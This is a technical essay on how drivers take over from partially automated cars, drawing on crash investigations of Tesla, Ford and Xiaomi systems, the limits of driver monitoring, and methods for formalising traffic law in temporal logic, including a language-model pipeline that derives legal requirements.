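Braking alone takes 70 metres at a firm 6 m/s². The driver's response time is harder to estimate. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as two degrees of steering or 10% of brake-pedal travel. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature, while the paper calculates an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers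 in real cars from four manufacturers.

| Response time | Distance before responding | Braking distance | Total distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (real-car average) | 33 m | 70 m | 103 m | 3.6 s |
| 2.72 s (average in the literature) | 79 m | 70 m | 149 m | 5.1 s |
| 5 s (invented slow driver) | 145 m | 70 m | 215 m | 7.4 s |

If a carmaker allows only enough time for the average driver to take over, slower drivers won't have enough. Some drivers take much longer than most, and average takeover times in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

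The form of the alert makes a smaller difference. Drivers watching a video responded to a visual alert in 2.42 seconds on average, and in 1.97 seconds when a sound accompanied it. A car at 65 mph travels 13 metres in the 0.45 seconds saved, which is relevant to Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert. However, response times differed by more than that between individual drivers. Warning drivers much earlier doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

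These studies mostly concern Level 3 systems, where the driver may look away. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, which ought to shorten the response. But when a system fails silently, it doesn't ask the driver to take over, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. The driver's first input also isn't full braking, so the distances in the table are somewhat low.

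*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from Level 2 driving on real roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them with factory systems and the rest with openpilot-based software. They analysed the 6,206 that remained after removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. Drivers supervise these systems this way all the time, and usually nobody reports it.

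The danger can continue after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. At 65 mph, the car covers 35 metres in that time.

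The data can't show how often supervision fails, because a collection of takeovers leaves out drivers who never took over. Many recordings come from volunteers who installed openpilot-based software and who may understand their cars better than most owners.

### Requests in time and requests too late

Ford's BlueCruise lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, and displays a message on the instrument panel when it switches back to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes data from a drive in San Antonio in February 2024 in which the system made this switch twice. Both times, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds. Later in the same drive, he hit a stationary car without braking. A driver's prompt response to a request is therefore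 weak evidence that they will notice a hazard when the car doesn't alert them.

Some drivers also miss the request. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential studies Ford did before BlueCruise went on sale. In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise, and 80% failed to notice the first flashing green light, the signal to take the wheel. They noticed later warnings. In a 2019 test of Ford's own system, 10% of drivers didn't respond to the first prompts.

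General Motors replied that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology. Ford said it improved its graphics and messages before release, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after a single drive. These are fair objections to applying the old percentages to today's cars, but a driver who understands a warning in a test can still miss it on a dull stretch of motorway.

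The crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in China's Anhui province on 29 March 2025 is an example of a late request for the driver to take over. The car was approaching roadworks at 116 km/h (72 mph) using Navigate on Autopilot, which manages speed, lane changes and ramps on highways. According to Xiaomi's timeline, reported by Carscoops, the system warned of an obstacle at 10:44:24 p.m. and began to brake. One second later the driver took control, steered 22 degrees to the left and applied 31% brake pressure. A second after that, the driver steered slightly to the right and increased the braking to 38%.

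AFP (2025) reported that the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and that three college students died. The driver had responded slightly faster than the real-car average, but the car still had about 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h, since $(97/116)^2 \approx 0.70$.

KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, or about four after the warning. By the formula above, a driver at that speed who responds in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 3.7 seconds of warning, so immediate hard braking might just have been enough. A driver with the 2.72-second average response would have needed 5.4 seconds. Braking at a third of full pressure is also natural for a driver who is still working out what is in the road.

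The driver may have been inattentive before the warning. According to Fortune (2025), Xiaomi initially reported alerts issued because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. But the timeline comes from Xiaomi, which released only part of the data. The timeline doesn't show when the system could first have detected the barrier, or whether a learned policy planned the path.

### Control that ends in the last second

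In 2022 NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) found that, on average, "Autopilot aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". The crashes happened between January 2018 and January 2022, before Tesla's first end-to-end version, so they are evidence about handovers and not about learned driving.

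NHTSA counted all 16 as Autopilot crashes, so disengaging before impact was a poor way to avoid blame, though some people read this finding as proof that Autopilot does it for that reason. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* explains that under the Standing General Order, carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so disengaging one second before impact doesn't keep a crash out of the federal data. The order dates only from June 2021, so it can't explain how Tesla designed the software for the earlier crashes.

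Autopilot's control could also have ended a fraction of a second before the crash for more ordinary reasons, such as emergency braking or a driver grabbing the wheel at the last moment. Collision warnings sounded just before most of the impacts, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. NHTSA gives no reason for the individual disengagements, and it reports only an average, which could conceal one much earlier disengagement among many very late ones. Proving an intention to avoid blame would require the software condition that ended control in each crash, or internal records of why Tesla chose it.

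The finding is still strong evidence against relying on the handover. At 65 mph, an obstacle one second away is 29 metres ahead, and even a driver who braked at 6 m/s² without any delay would hit it at about 50 mph.

But the drivers could have acted much earlier. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, long enough even for the hypothetical slow driver in the table. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Tesla's data recorded all of them as having their hands on the wheel, but a driver could pass that check without noticing the fire engine ahead. Nine of these cars gave no visual or chime alert about driver engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of the nine gave none during the whole final period of Autopilot use.

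Automated control can also end because the tyres lose their grip. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. In 145 of them, the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road. It generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost lane centring, and often hit a barrier. A driver who takes over at that point has to control a car that is already skidding.

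Some drivers don't know that correcting such a departure is their job. In Ford's studies, a quarter of the people who drove the Cadillac believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if its steering failed and the car veered out of its lane. 60% believed this of Ford's own system in 2019.

### Steering that ends while the speed stays the same

Autopilot combines Autosteer with a cruise control that follows traffic. Turning the wheel can cancel Autosteer but leave the cruise control on. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which the driver seemed to have done this by accident or without realising it, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

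The agency examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Even a small error in a car's heading can take it over the lane line in that time. At 65 mph, a car pointing one degree off the direction of its lane drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. If it is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, it reaches the line in less than two seconds.

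NHTSA blames both inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and Autosteer switched off when the driver pushed through the resistance, so a small correction could leave the driver with a car that held its speed but not its lane. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested avoided this by pausing lane centring when the driver steered and then resuming it automatically. Constant resistance also discourages drivers from making corrections, so they get less practice at the task they are supposed to be ready for.

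A driver can also believe that the system is on when it isn't. After a Ford F-150 hit a guardrail near Toledo, Ohio, a Ford engineer who was a passenger told the company that BlueCruise wouldn't turn off. Ford said its data showed that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active for 20 seconds and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, The Wall Street Journal reports. Outsiders have only Ford's account of the data, but if it is right, the driver and passenger misunderstood who was controlling the truck.

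### Stopped on a freeway

The Next Web reports that two crashes in October 2025 killed the drivers of Teslas that were stationary in live freeway lanes. On 6 October, at about 9:25 p.m., a lorry struck a 2020 Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

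In August 2026 Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which give each car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Florida troopers had been unable to explain why the Florida car was stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. Electrek reports that Tesla says it has the event-data recorder, telematics and video from the Arizona car. But Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and the operating-area field in both reports, so the public can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD.

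NHTSA's current reporting rules allow these redactions by letting companies claim confidentiality for exactly these three fields, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Consumer Reports argues that the public should rarely be denied the narrative, since it describes an event on a public road.

The car may have stopped because the system braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, because of a fault, or because the driver stopped it. The stop may also have been a deliberate fallback for an unresponsive driver. BlueCruise, for example, responds to a driver who ignores its escalating alerts by slowing to 10 km/h when it can see the lane lines and no vehicle is ahead, and by stopping completely when it can't see the lines. If a driver had fallen ill, a stop in the lane could be the result of the emergency and not its cause.

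"Verified Engaged" doesn't show what made the car stop, so investigators can't tell from it which of these happened. They need the order of events, including when the car began to brake, what alerts it gave and whether the driver touched a pedal. Stopping the car protects an unresponsive driver from the danger of driving on, but it can also expose them to traffic from behind. The driver of an approaching lorry also has limited time to react, and a loaded lorry usually needs more than 70 metres to stop.

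### Failures in which nothing is handed over

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns silent failures, in which the system's perception of the road, or its planned path, doesn't match the real hazard. The system issues no takeover request because it detects no problem. The paper describes earlier experiments in which drivers braked later and took over less well in silent failures than when driving manually.

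Experiments may underestimate the problem because the participants usually have some idea of what is coming. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and participants had to notice the danger themselves. The experimenters had told them that the system might make detection errors and cause a collision. An owner whose car has driven well for months has less reason to expect a collision.

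In 211 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed for its 2024 analysis, a Tesla drove into a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, the agency could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
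| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 65 mph, a driver with the average response reported in the literature needs 5.1 seconds to stop. By that measure, an attentive driver could have avoided roughly half of these crashes by braking alone. Actual speeds varied, and some drivers could have steered around the hazard or at least slowed down. But among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all.

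These figures support arguments both for and against relying on driver supervision, because drivers could have prevented many of the crashes but prevented none of them. NHTSA started from crashes, so the figures don't show what proportion of hazards drivers catch.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were driving at night in BlueCruise's hands-free mode. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

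In San Antonio, a car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the centre lane, and moments later the Ford hit a Honda standing there at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. A gaze-tracking camera showed that in the last five seconds the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. He had been following navigation directions to a charging station. At 74.7 mph, the car travelled about 53 metres during his 1.6-second glance at the screen.

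The monitoring software classified the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds. It issued an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The driver had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the stationary Honda was roughly 270 metres ahead, far enough for him to stop comfortably. The alert evidently made him look back at the road for a moment, but without paying attention. A stricter timer would have produced more alerts, but it is uncertain whether another one would have prevented the crash.

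The Philadelphia driver was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. She was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. When investigators put another driver in the same position, holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

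The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond, due to distraction from overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause in both cases. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

One cause was a written rule that above 65 mph, the cruise control doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid needless braking for bridges and signs. Both drivers were above that speed, so the system they were supervising would not slow down for a stationary car. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control isn't a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the rule.

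Emergency braking might have helped, since it has no such cut-off. But Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of camera-and-radar systems to identify a stationary target with enough confidence under these conditions. The investigation doesn't establish that BlueCruise uses an end-to-end driving policy, but a learned policy that drove past the same hazard without an alert would leave the driver with the same problem.

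### What driver monitoring measures

Driver monitoring measures signs of attention, such as hands on the wheel or eyes towards the windscreen. A weight on the steering wheel can imitate a hand, and a driver whose eyes point forward may be reading a phone. A camera also can't easily distinguish a driver who is watching the road carefully from one who is staring at it absently.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets requirements that the Fords in the two crashes could not meet. To earn a top rating, a car must warn the driver after a three-second look away from the road, or after glances away that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The timer resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver exceeded the ten-second limit, and in the last five seconds before the crash he never looked up long enough to reset the timer. Euro NCAP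 also requires the car to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports have begun rating the safeguards in partial automation. The institute checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a mock phone, and whether a driver can defeat the check for hands on the wheel. The NTSB notes that results varied between makers and that the two organisations sometimes disagreed about the same vehicle. A good rating shows that a system detects certain kinds of distraction in a test, but not how many drivers will respond in time when the car makes an error.

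The NTSB credits Ford's system with using a camera as well as a wheel sensor, and with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads. By contrast, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier in 2024 because Autopilot combined permissive operation with weak driver engagement controls. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those controls, but NHTSA opened a recall query after crashes in cars that already had the update from that recall.

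Since 2024 Tesla's main driver monitor has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if something covers the camera, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. The video can't show how common this is, but sunglasses are an ordinary thing to wear while driving.

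### Responsibility and the ability to respond

The makers say that the driver is responsible, knows this and gets a warning when attention lapses. Ford says its technology is safer than unassisted driving if the driver pays attention. It also told Skores, as reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, agrees that the driver is in charge ("you're driving").

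Whether the driver can take control depends mostly on Ford's condition that the driver is paying attention. According to the NTSB, decades of research across several industries show that people are poor at monitoring automation. Studies on real roads have found that drivers are more likely to do other things, and look away for longer, when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Participants in Ford's 2018 study worried that they would become "too complacent or lazy".

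Driver complacency can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one error in 1,000, so one error per million miles goes uncorrected. If a new version makes one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 100, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. If the driver stayed as alert as before, it would fall to one per ten million miles. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real miss rate for current systems.

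The more than half a billion miles of BlueCruise use that Ford cites don't by themselves show that the system is safe. Since 2021, Ford has reported 32 crashes in which it suspected its automation was engaged, three of them fatal. The true number may be higher. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash only when the NTSB contacted it about a month later.

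NHTSA stated in 2022 that driver misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. A maker that knows its drivers will look at screens has to account for that in its design.

The traffic-violation investigation, PE25012, concerns a harder problem, since even an attentive driver may not have time to respond. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA plans to assess whether drivers had a warning or adequate time to respond when FSD did something unexpected, which is what it means in practice by asking whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

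Whether the driver can take control in time depends on the manoeuvre. If a car stopped at a red light pulls away at 2 m/s², a driver who responds in 1.14 seconds presses the brake after the car has moved 1.3 metres, and can probably stop it near the line. A driver who responds in 2.72 seconds brakes after the car has moved 7.4 metres, when it may already be in the path of crossing traffic. If a car in the middle of its lane starts to move sideways towards oncoming traffic at one metre per second, it reaches the centre line in 0.9 seconds, before either driver responds.

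The driver also has to decide that the manoeuvre is wrong. Tesla says its network can learn to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane when appropriate, so a supervising driver can't treat every crossing of the line as an error. Waiting to see whether the crossing is justified uses up the time available to take over.

Showing the driver what the car is about to do could provide some of that time. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures. This works only if the display shows the path the car will actually follow, and shows it early enough. If the policy changes its plan less than a second before the car crosses the line, even an attentive driver with a better display has too little time to react, so the car itself has to rule out the manoeuvre.

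## Writing traffic law in a form software can check

A car's software can rule out an illegal manoeuvre only if "illegal" is defined in a form it can compute. A rule monitor checks a driven or planned path against a formal version of a traffic rule. It works for both modular systems and end-to-end policies because it needs only the path and the surroundings, not the calculations that produced the path.

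California's red-light law is a good test case. *Vehicle Code section 21453*, as published by Public.Law, requires a driver facing a steady red light to stop at the marked line and "remain stopped until an indication to proceed is shown". Leaving aside the exceptions for now, the rule is "stop at the line on red and stay until green".

### Facts that software can measure

Engineers first have to replace the words of the law with facts that software can compute from sensors and a map. For a traffic light, these facts are the colour of the light for the car's lane, the distance from the front bumper to the line, and the speed. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did this for German intersections in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They count a car as stationary if its measured speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero, and a stop line as "in front" if it is ahead of the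 car and less than one metre away. They count a car as passing the line if the line is in front at one time step but not at the next.

Whether a driver has broken a rule can depend on such numbers. The stop-sign rule in the same paper requires the car to stand for three seconds no more than one metre before the line. A driver who waits for three seconds 1.2 metres short of the line and then drives on breaks this rule, though a police officer would probably be satisfied. Maierhofer and colleagues based their rules on the German traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers, but they chose both limits themselves, as adjustable parameters.

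### The rule as a formula

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). The simplest version can't express a duration such as three seconds, but metric temporal logic can, so *TR2MTL* (2024) uses language models to translate traffic rules into that logic. Signal temporal logic can also express durations, and it writes each fact as a comparison between a number and zero.

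Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the stop line, positive before the line and negative beyond it. The rule is then

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{red} \wedge d>0) \Rightarrow (d>0)\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{green}\big)$$

In words, whenever the light is red and the car is before the line, the car must stay before the line until the light turns green. A car that reaches the line on red has to stop to satisfy the formula, even though the formula doesn't mention stopping. The formula doesn't apply to a car that was already past the line when the light turned red.

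A simpler formula, "if the light is red, the car eventually stops before the line", would be too weak, because a car could satisfy it by stopping and then driving on while the light is still red. Some of the Teslas in NHTSA's red-light reports allegedly did this.

The longer formula is still looser than the statute. A driver who stops three metres short and then rolls up to the line satisfies the formula but hasn't "remained stopped". Requiring the speed to stay at zero would fix this, but would also flag every driver who closes a gap in a queue.

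### The robustness score

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a path came to breaking the rule. The robustness score does. It is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if the path breaks it, and its size is the margin. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, give the standard definition. The score of "$d>0$" can simply be $d$. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two scores, "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the smallest over time. For "until", starting at time step $k$, the score is

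$$\rho_{\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}\, \varphi_2}(k) = \max_{k' \ge k}\ \min\Big(\rho_{\varphi_2}(k'),\ \min_{k \le \tau \le k'} \rho_{\varphi_1}(\tau)\Big)$$

The calculation takes each moment $k'$ as a possible end of the wait, finds the smallest margin up to then, and keeps the largest result. A colour has no natural margin, so "green" scores +100 when the light is green and −100 otherwise. The wait can then end only on green, and the score is the car's smallest distance to the line up to that moment.

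Here are two invented paths, with distances in metres:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | red | red | red | red | red | red | red | red | green |
| Path A | 20 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Path B | 20 | 11 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Path A scores +1.2 and is legal. Path B stops 0.6 metres before the line, then creeps over it, and scores −0.9. The "always" at the start of the formula doesn't change either value. The robustness score changes sign at the line, whereas the behaviour-cloning loss can be the same for stopping too early and stopping too late.

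Lin and colleagues also define the time to violation as the first step at which a path breaks the rule. For path B, this is second 6. The car could still have complied as late as second 5, because it was standing still and only had to stay there. A car approaching at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² has to start braking no later than about 19 metres before the line.

The score ignores speed. Five metres before the line, a stationary car and a car moving at 15 m/s have the same margin, although the second can't stop in time. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, address this by sampling many paths the car could take next and estimating how likely a fact is to stay true. They then train a faster statistical model to approximate the result. Their method also puts everything on one scale, whereas the basic score may compare metres with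 metres per second and so depend on the choice of units.

A monitor that runs while the car drives has to evaluate an unfinished path. At second 3, neither path has broken the rule, but the light hasn't turned green either, so the formula is not yet true or false. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) extended the score to such partial recordings in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*.

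Compliance rates can mislead even when every vehicle is judged correctly. In drone recordings of German intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and they counted as compliant because a rule of the form "if you pass a stop sign, then..." is automatically true for them. Compliance among drivers who faced a stop sign must have been lower, and many of them rolled through slowly or stopped on or just beyond the line. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A robustness score would separate the vehicles that stopped late from any that drove straight through.

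### Where the translation fails

"Until green" was a simplification, and so was "red". The codes and handbooks distinguish several situations that look much the same to a system that only detects a red lamp:

| Signal | What the driver must or may do | Extra facts the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady red disc, California | Stop, then turn right if it is safe and no sign prohibits it | The intended turn, signs, other traffic |
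| Red arrow, California | Stay stopped until a green light or green arrow appears | The shape of the lamp |
| Flashing red, California | Stop, then proceed as at a stop sign | The lamp's state over time |
| Red with a green-arrow sign, Germany | Stop, then turn right if the way is clear | The sign beside the light |

Adding an exception to a formula is easy when the facts it depends on are available. The German rules in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* exempt right turns at a green-arrow sign from the normal red-light rule and apply a separate priority rule. But they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. "Unless an officer waves the car through" takes one line of logic, but the car then has to recognise the officer and the gesture, and work out which driver the gesture is for.

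Even a simple exception to a traffic rule can be written incorrectly as a formula. *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, by Manas and Paschke, extends the red-light rule to cover an ambulance coming up behind a waiting car. The formula is satisfied if the car stands before the line, or if it crosses the line with a priority vehicle behind it. Manas and Paschke consider it a violation if the car stays put and blocks the ambulance, but the formula as printed is satisfied in that case too, because the car is still standing before the line. The formula permits the car to move but doesn't oblige it to, so a second rule must require it to give way. They also mention other research that used deontic logic, which separates obligations, prohibitions and permissions, for overtaking rules in Queensland.

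They also assume that the car detects the exception correctly, and for brevity they left out the check for a siren or blue light. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 37 metres. They suggest checking for exceptions only when, for example, the car has detected a priority vehicle or a pedestrian.

Vague wording is harder to handle than exceptions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". The DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to turn on red "when it is safe", and the statute requires them to yield to any vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". The German formalisation replaces similar language with thresholds. For example, a car endangers another vehicle if it makes that vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more when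 the two are within 15 metres, or if that vehicle will reach the shared part of the intersection within a second. These thresholds are sensible, but no legislature has approved them, and a court could still find a driver who stayed within them all at fault.

Duties can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formalised rules in parallel to find conflicts before a car meets them. This doesn't settle which duty takes priority, which can differ between places. A monitor therefore needs data on where the car is and which version of the law is in force there.

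### Ranking rules that conflict

If a van blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses solid lines may have to wait until the van moves. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to decide such cases. Each rule gives every possible path $x$ a number $r(x)$ for how badly the path breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ breaks less badly.

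A robustness score can be converted into such a number. A positive score becomes 0, and any other score becomes the size of the violation. Path A at the red light would get 0 and path B would get 0.9.

For a blocked lane, Censi and colleagues compare four paths. Applied to the van, with 1 for a violation, they look like this:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the van | Over the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
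| Stop behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second longest |
| Cross the line on a wider path | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

They put "don't get blocked" at the top and path length at the bottom, and at first leave the other two rules unranked. Stopping is then the worst option, and the wide path is worse than the narrower crossing because it is longer. The choice between squeezing past the van and crossing the line stays open until the other two rules are ranked. The car crosses if keeping clear of the van ranks above not crossing the line, and squeezes past if the ranking is reversed.

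If another car is coming the other way, a top-ranked rule against collisions excludes both paths over the line. The self-driving car will then squeeze past the van rather than wait, because being blocked still counts as worse than being too close. One remedy is to count the lane as blocked only after a minute. Stopping and squeezing past then score the same on everything except path length, so the car takes the shorter path and waits. Once the oncoming car has gone, it crosses the line to keep clear of the van, provided the ranking puts clearance above staying inside the line.

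The weakness of strict ranking is that the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If the clearance rule counted every centimetre, the car would keep moving further into the oncoming lane to get slightly further from the van. Censi and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed minimum clearance. They also let developers rank two rules equally and weigh them against each other.

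A ranking can also contain disputed moral choices. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't avoid a collision, and its rules rank crashes that would be its own fault as worse than others. It therefore hits an object in its lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Ideally, they say, national regulations would set such priorities after public debate, and regional rulebooks would be added to a shared base.

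If an end-to-end policy outputs only one path, a rulebook can measure how badly that path breaks the rules but can't select a better one, because it has no alternatives to compare.

### Deriving requirements with a language model

Writing all these rules by hand is slow, and laws change. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to find which Chinese traffic laws apply in a given situation and what they require. They split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, and built a tree of 227 tags for features such as T-intersections, work zones and weather.

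For each provision and tag, Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a situation with the feature the tag names. The researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a short string of numerical inputs for each tag to help the model recognise it. In a given driving situation, the software retrieves a provision only if all of its tags are present. The language model then sorts the retrieved requirements into what the car must do and what it must not do.

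The team checked the matching by comparing the model's tags with human annotations on provisions the model hadn't been trained on. Without the trained inputs, the model found 95.6% of the correct tags, but only 19.3% of the tags it chose were correct. For instance, it attached "intersection" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights. With the trained inputs, it found 95.3% of the correct tags, and 76.3% of the tags it chose were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative.

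For the second step, the team reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and wrote the correct requirements for each by hand. The F1 score for matching words was 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, roughly double the 0.364 and 0.390 of the best alternatives. Jian and colleagues report these as relative gains of 36.9% and 38.2%, but those figures are differences in percentage points.

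Word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy. If the correct requirement is "keep speed below 30 km/h" and the model writes "keep speed below 50 km/h", four of five words match and the F1 score is 0.8, higher than the pipeline's average. The pipeline also scored 0.590 and 0.695 on a measure of similarity in meaning. None of these figures measures the share of requirements a lawyer would accept.

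The unaided model did well on standard driving-licence questions but poorly on the recorded scenarios, so the ability to answer questions about the law was evidently not enough to apply it. Jian and colleagues attached derived requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of mapped road in nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China. This could help with local differences in traffic rules, but software still can't check a rule such as "yield to pedestrians" until someone sets thresholds for it.

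### A field test of 20 driving systems

Jian and colleagues then installed their monitor in cars at a national autonomous-driving competition in China. Twenty systems from research institutions drove on real roads through 15 scenarios with virtual traffic. The monitor received the paths of each car and the virtual road users in real time and flagged violations.

More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at intersections without signals, or pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen broke lane-marking rules by crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes across solid white lines, or continuing to straddle a dashed line.

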